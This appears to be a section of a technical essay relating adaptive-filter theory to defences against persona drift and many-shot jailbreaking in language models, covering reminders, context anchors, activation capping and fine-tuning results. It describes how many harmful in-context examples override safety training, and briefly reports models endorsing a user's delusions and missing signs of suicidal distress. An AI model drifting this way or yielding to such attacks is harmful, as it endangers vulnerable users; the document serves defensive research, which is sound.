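An engineer can keep a filter's estimate from drifting by giving it fresh evidence, resetting its stored state, confining it to a permitted region or lowering its gain. Researchers have tried a counterpart of each on language models. Reminders slowed drift, but their effect faded quickly. Compaction didn't reset drifted models. One short instruction changed how a model described itself for about a hundred messages, far longer than we would expect if the model had a short memory. Limiting activations cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent, and one training method nearly removed the effect of adding more bad examples.

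### Reminders as single pieces of evidence

A filter treats a reminder as one more piece of evidence, so the reminder's effect should fade at the filter's forgetting rate. In the earlier example, the model has a loop gain of 0.95 and a constant push holds its deviation at 2 points. If a reminder removes 0.5 points, drift then resumes, and half of the benefit is gone after about 14 turns and nine tenths after 45. Reminders every 10 turns lower the average deviation from 2 points to 1, and reminders every 20 turns lower it to 1.5.

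*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, tested reminders in 1,200 simulated conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judging models rated the student's latest replies on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. With no intervention, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student stopped showing most of the assigned symptoms.

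Some interventions repeated the whole persona description, and others were two-sentence reminders of it. The researchers inserted them either on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, or on an adaptive one, whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from the first rating. They also had a monitoring model compare each symptom with its level at the first rating and give the student model specific instructions on what to correct. The rates of decline in the table start at the second rating.

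| Intervention | First total | Last total | Decline per rating | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full description, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

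The benefit faded between scheduled prompts. With short reminders, the total fell by 0.6 points across intervals that contained a prompt and by 4.8 across the others. With full descriptions, it rose by 0.8 across intervals that contained a prompt and fell by 5.2 across the others. Part of the fall in intervals without a prompt was a steep drop at the start, before any prompt had been given. In the conversations without intervention, that drop was about 8 points. If it was as large here, the total still fell by an average of 3 to 4 points in the later intervals without a prompt. That is more than the usual 2.4, as we would expect if the student was also losing what the last prompt had restored.

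A follow-up experiment used five scheduled prompts instead of three. At the sixth rating, when only the five-prompt conversations had just received a prompt, their totals were 3.4 points higher with short reminders and 4.6 points higher with full descriptions. At the last rating, when both groups had just received a prompt, the differences were only 1.3 and 0.3 points. With a long memory, the effects of the two extra prompts would have accumulated. The researchers ran the two schedules separately, so the comparison is only approximate.

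These results don't measure λ directly, because the software deleted each prompt from the context after a single reply. Any lasting benefit had to come from the improved replies, which stayed in the transcript. A reminder left in the conversation might work for longer.

Adaptive timing had no clear advantage, although it typically produced four or five fixed-text prompts per conversation instead of three. This fits the simple calculation above, in which a reminder shifts the estimate by a fixed amount whenever it arrives. The content of the reminder mattered more than its timing. The specific instruction depended on the size and direction of the error, as an LMS correction does, whereas a fixed reminder is the same whether the student has become too calm or too restless. But the monitor used the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so the specific instructions may have improved the student's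 scores more than its portrayal of the role. They also didn't stop the decline entirely. Similarly, restating goals in Dongre and colleagues' customer-service simulations reduced divergence but didn't eliminate it.

### Compaction and anchors

Resetting a filter returns its estimate to the starting value. A transformer has no separate estimate to reset, only the text in its context. Compaction replaces most of that text with a summary, so it might act as a reset.

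*ContextEcho* compared Claude Sonnet 5's answers to personal questions before and after 169 compactions in real coding sessions. The drift gap changed by −0.03 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.02. The average gap was only about 0.17 points, so there was little to reset, but the interval still rules out a complete reset, which would have lowered the gap by 0.17. In the main session, where three of the four Claude models tested had much larger gaps, compaction raised the gap about as often as it lowered it. One possible reason is that the summary keeps enough of the session's style to sustain the drift, since the drift didn't depend on the details of the real history.

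The researchers then tried an anchor, an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted once after the session. In it, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then demonstrates how to answer a request with a single bare command. This table gives Sonnet 5's average score, where 3 is the usual Assistant manner.

| Inserted text | Score |
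|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Exchanges of the same structure about other subjects | 1.90–2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

Any structured exchange helped a little, which suggests that part of the effect is a general return to a more formal style. The anchor's text added about 0.9 points over the better of two closely matched placebos. Stating the instructions twice worked just as well, though the second statement always came directly before the question.

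The anchor's advantage over the placebo was 0.83 points immediately and 0.99 points about 100 messages later. If its influence had decayed with a λ of 0.9 per message, almost none would have remained by then. But its effect on output format faded. On four tasks with strict formats, Sonnet 5 complied 82 percent of the time without the anchor, 95 percent right after it and 85 percent about 100 messages later. Exponential forgetting with a λ of about 0.986, or an effective memory of about 70 messages, would produce this decline, but the estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 20 sessions.

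A single forgetting factor can't describe both results, but lookup by relevance could explain why they differ. A question about a favourite programming language closely matches a statement that the model has no preferences, so attention can retrieve that statement at almost any distance. The format tasks had no such match because the anchor demonstrated a different format.

The anchor also doesn't return a model to its earlier state, as a reset would. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.88 after meaningless filler and 2.77 with the anchor, so the anchor made its manner more reserved than it was without drift. Starting a new conversation does reset the model, but it also discards useful evidence. When Sonnet 4.6 continued a coding task, its next tool call was more accurate with the session's recent text than with equally long text from another task, mainly where the recent text concerned the same kind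 of work.

### A floor under the activations

Projection lets a filter learn freely within a permitted region. If an update takes the estimate outside, the filter moves it to the nearest permitted value. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) uses this method in a controller that makes an LMS update, then projects the result onto the set of parameters still considered possible. If a thermostat guarantees that a room stays between 15 and 25 degrees, a filter estimating the room's temperature would replace an update of 27 with 25. Unlike leakage, which pulls on the estimate at every step, projection does nothing while the estimate stays inside the region.

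Lu and colleagues applied a similar limit to a model's position on the Assistant Axis and called it activation capping. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled here to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted position. Suppose τ is 5. If the position h·v is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to exactly 5. Activity in all directions at right angles to the axis stays the same. Despite its name, the cap is a floor, because higher values are closer to the Assistant.

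To choose τ, Lu and colleagues examined 912,000 replies in which the models acted as themselves or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of position, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The average position of ordinary Assistant replies was close to this value, so the floor affects ordinary replies as well as extreme ones. If ordinary positions are spread evenly around their average, it alters about half of them.

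Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a harmful persona. Performance did not fall overall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the percentile, so performance might fall more on new tasks. Many harmful replies also remained. Without capping, such prompts drew harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models studied, and a 60 percent reduction would lower a rate of 80 percent to 32 percent.

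Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but applying capping. Qwen no longer endorsed a user's delusions about having awakened it, and Llama recognised suicidal thoughts as a sign of distress. These are individual cases, but they involve gradual drift, whereas the 1,100 prompts assign a persona at once.

Unlike classical projection, which corrects the stored estimate that the next update starts from, capping corrects activations while the model reads and writes and leaves the earlier text unchanged. If the cap were removed, the model would again respond to whatever evidence that text contains. The cap also restricts activations along only one axis, and in *ContextEcho*, pushing Qwen back along this axis failed to restore its usual way of describing itself.

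### Changing the prior or the gain

Training can make a model more resistant to its context by lowering the prior log odds of an unwanted behaviour or by reducing how much each example shifts those odds. In the persona law, the second change lowers c, the strength of the evidence, which acts as a gain. The table gives the log odds of the behaviour with α = 0.5, where zero means even odds.

| Examples | Prior −4, c = 1 | Prior −6, c = 1 | Prior −4, c = 0.5 |
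|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | −4 |
| 16 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 36 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 64 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 144 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The lower prior delays the crossover from 16 examples to 36, but the curve keeps the same shape and stays 2 units below the original. Halving c delays the crossover to 64 examples, and the gap below the original curve keeps growing because each example counts for half as much.

If evidence accumulates without limit, a lower prior only delays the change. But if forgetting kept the total evidence below 6 units, lowering the prior from −4 to −7 would prevent the crossover. The unresolved choice between memory laws therefore matters for safety training.

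Anil and colleagues (2024), who first described how many bad examples can override safety training, found that fine-tuning changed the starting point of the curve but not its slope. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the opposite with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations, number sequences to preserve in-context learning, and contexts full of bad replies followed by one good reply.

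They measured the negative log-likelihood of an inappropriate reply, which falls as the reply becomes more probable. A straight line fitted the log-log plot of this measure against the number of examples. A negative slope means that more examples make the inappropriate reply more likely, and the intercept reflects the model's initial resistance. The values below are for prompts from which software would strip the standard markers between speakers. Each slope is the change per doubling of the number of examples.

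| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, second set | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, third set | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In three of the four sets, the slope went from negative to slightly positive while the intercept barely changed, so training mainly lowered the gain in the law. With the markers left in place and as many examples as the context could fit (at most 48), judging models rated 96 to 100 percent of the fine-tuned model's replies appropriate, up from 3 to 79 percent before fine-tuning.

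For the first set of harmful requests, the slope stayed negative, so training slowed the change without stopping it. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on these requests at roughly 250 examples. They tested only one small model, and a curve that is flat up to 48 examples might not stay flat at a thousand.

### The cost of a low gain

A low gain slows good changes as well as bad ones, just as it slowed the thermometer filter's response to the open window. A model with a uniformly low gain would need many more examples to learn a user's preferred format, and more objections before it stopped repeating a mistake. If it drifted anyway, it would also return to normal more slowly.

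The fine-tuned Llama avoided this drawback on the one learning task that Ackerman and Panickssery tested. It had to infer from up to 64 examples that it should label strings of ones and zeros as odd or even, and it did as well as before fine-tuning. Training therefore seems to have lowered the gain for bad conduct but not for examples in general, much as a classical filter can use a different gain in each direction. However, the training data included number sequences specifically to protect this ability, and labelling numbers is very different from accepting a correction about tone.

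In long, harmless conversations, two judging models comparing replies in pairs preferred the original model 52 to 59 percent of the time and the fine-tuned one 18 to 23 percent. Judged one at a time, the replies were equally acceptable. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, which may reflect the style of its training data more than any change in gain. An experimenter could measure any loss of adaptability directly by counting how many examples or corrections each version needs before it adopts a harmless new manner, such as bluntness.

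### A guarantee against the worst case

Most of the classical results treat noise as random, but an attacker chooses text on purpose. In *H∞ Optimality of the LMS Algorithm*, Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1996) studied filters under arbitrary disturbances. The H∞ ("H infinity") criterion measures a filter's performance by the largest ratio of total squared error to total squared disturbance that any sequence of disturbances can cause.

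Let d be the true weights minus the estimated ones, and u = x·d the error in predicting the undisturbed output. The filter sees e = u + v, where v is the disturbance. After an LMS update,

|d(new)|²/μ = |d|²/μ − 2ue + μ|x|²e²

If μ|x|² is at most 1, the right side is at most |d|²/μ + v² − u². Rearranging gives

u² ≤ v² + (|d|² − |d(new)|²)/μ

When we add this up over all steps, the terms in d cancel except for the first and last, so

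total u² ≤ total v² + |d(start)|²/μ

The ratio of the left side to the right side therefore never exceeds 1, whatever the disturbances are. If the inputs keep carrying enough information in total, no filter that uses only past data can guarantee a lower limit. An adversary can choose disturbances that make every output match the filter's initial prediction. The observed error is then zero, so the filter doesn't update, and each prediction is wrong by exactly the size of the disturbance.

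RLS has no such guarantee. *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, a paper by the same researchers, compares the two methods on inputs of 1 and −1. The worst ratio for RLS grew with the number of observations, while for LMS it stayed at 1. The most harmful disturbance for RLS opposed the true output early on and then disappeared. Without forgetting, RLS is slow to correct the resulting errors because its gain falls with time. A language model that weighted all its context equally would have the same weakness, so hostile text near the start could influence it long afterwards.

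The theorem applies to a linear filter with a fixed target and a small enough gain. A DeltaNet layer with keys of length 1 and a constant write strength below 1 would meet the gain condition, though real layers vary the write strength. The guarantee would cover only what that layer stores, not the behaviour the whole network produces from it. For nonlinear models trained by backpropagation, Hassibi and colleagues prove only a local version. It requires a good starting point and small disturbances, and hostile text is unlikely to be a small disturbance.

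Even where the theorem holds, it limits amplification but does not prevent harm. Suppose an attacker raises 100 thermometer readings by 1 degree each, and an LMS filter with a gain of 0.1 starts at the correct value. The total squared disturbance is 100 and the total squared error is about 85, so the guarantee holds, but the estimate ends almost exactly 1 degree too high, as the attacker intended. A longer attack has a larger total disturbance and can cause more total error. The theorem is not a reason to choose a low gain either, because the starting error counts for more when the gain is small. Hassibi and colleagues describe H∞ filters as over-conservative, since they have to allow for every possible disturbance. When the noise is random and its size is known, a Kalman filter does better on average.

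Projection can add the missing limit by moving any estimate that falls outside a permitted region back to the nearest point in it. If the region is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, and contains the true weights, this move never increases the distance |d|. The inequality still holds, and the estimate can't leave the region however long the attack continues. An engineer can state such a region in advance for a room's temperature, but nobody has established one for a chatbot's character. A floor at the 25th percentile of one axis is a single boundary chosen empirically.
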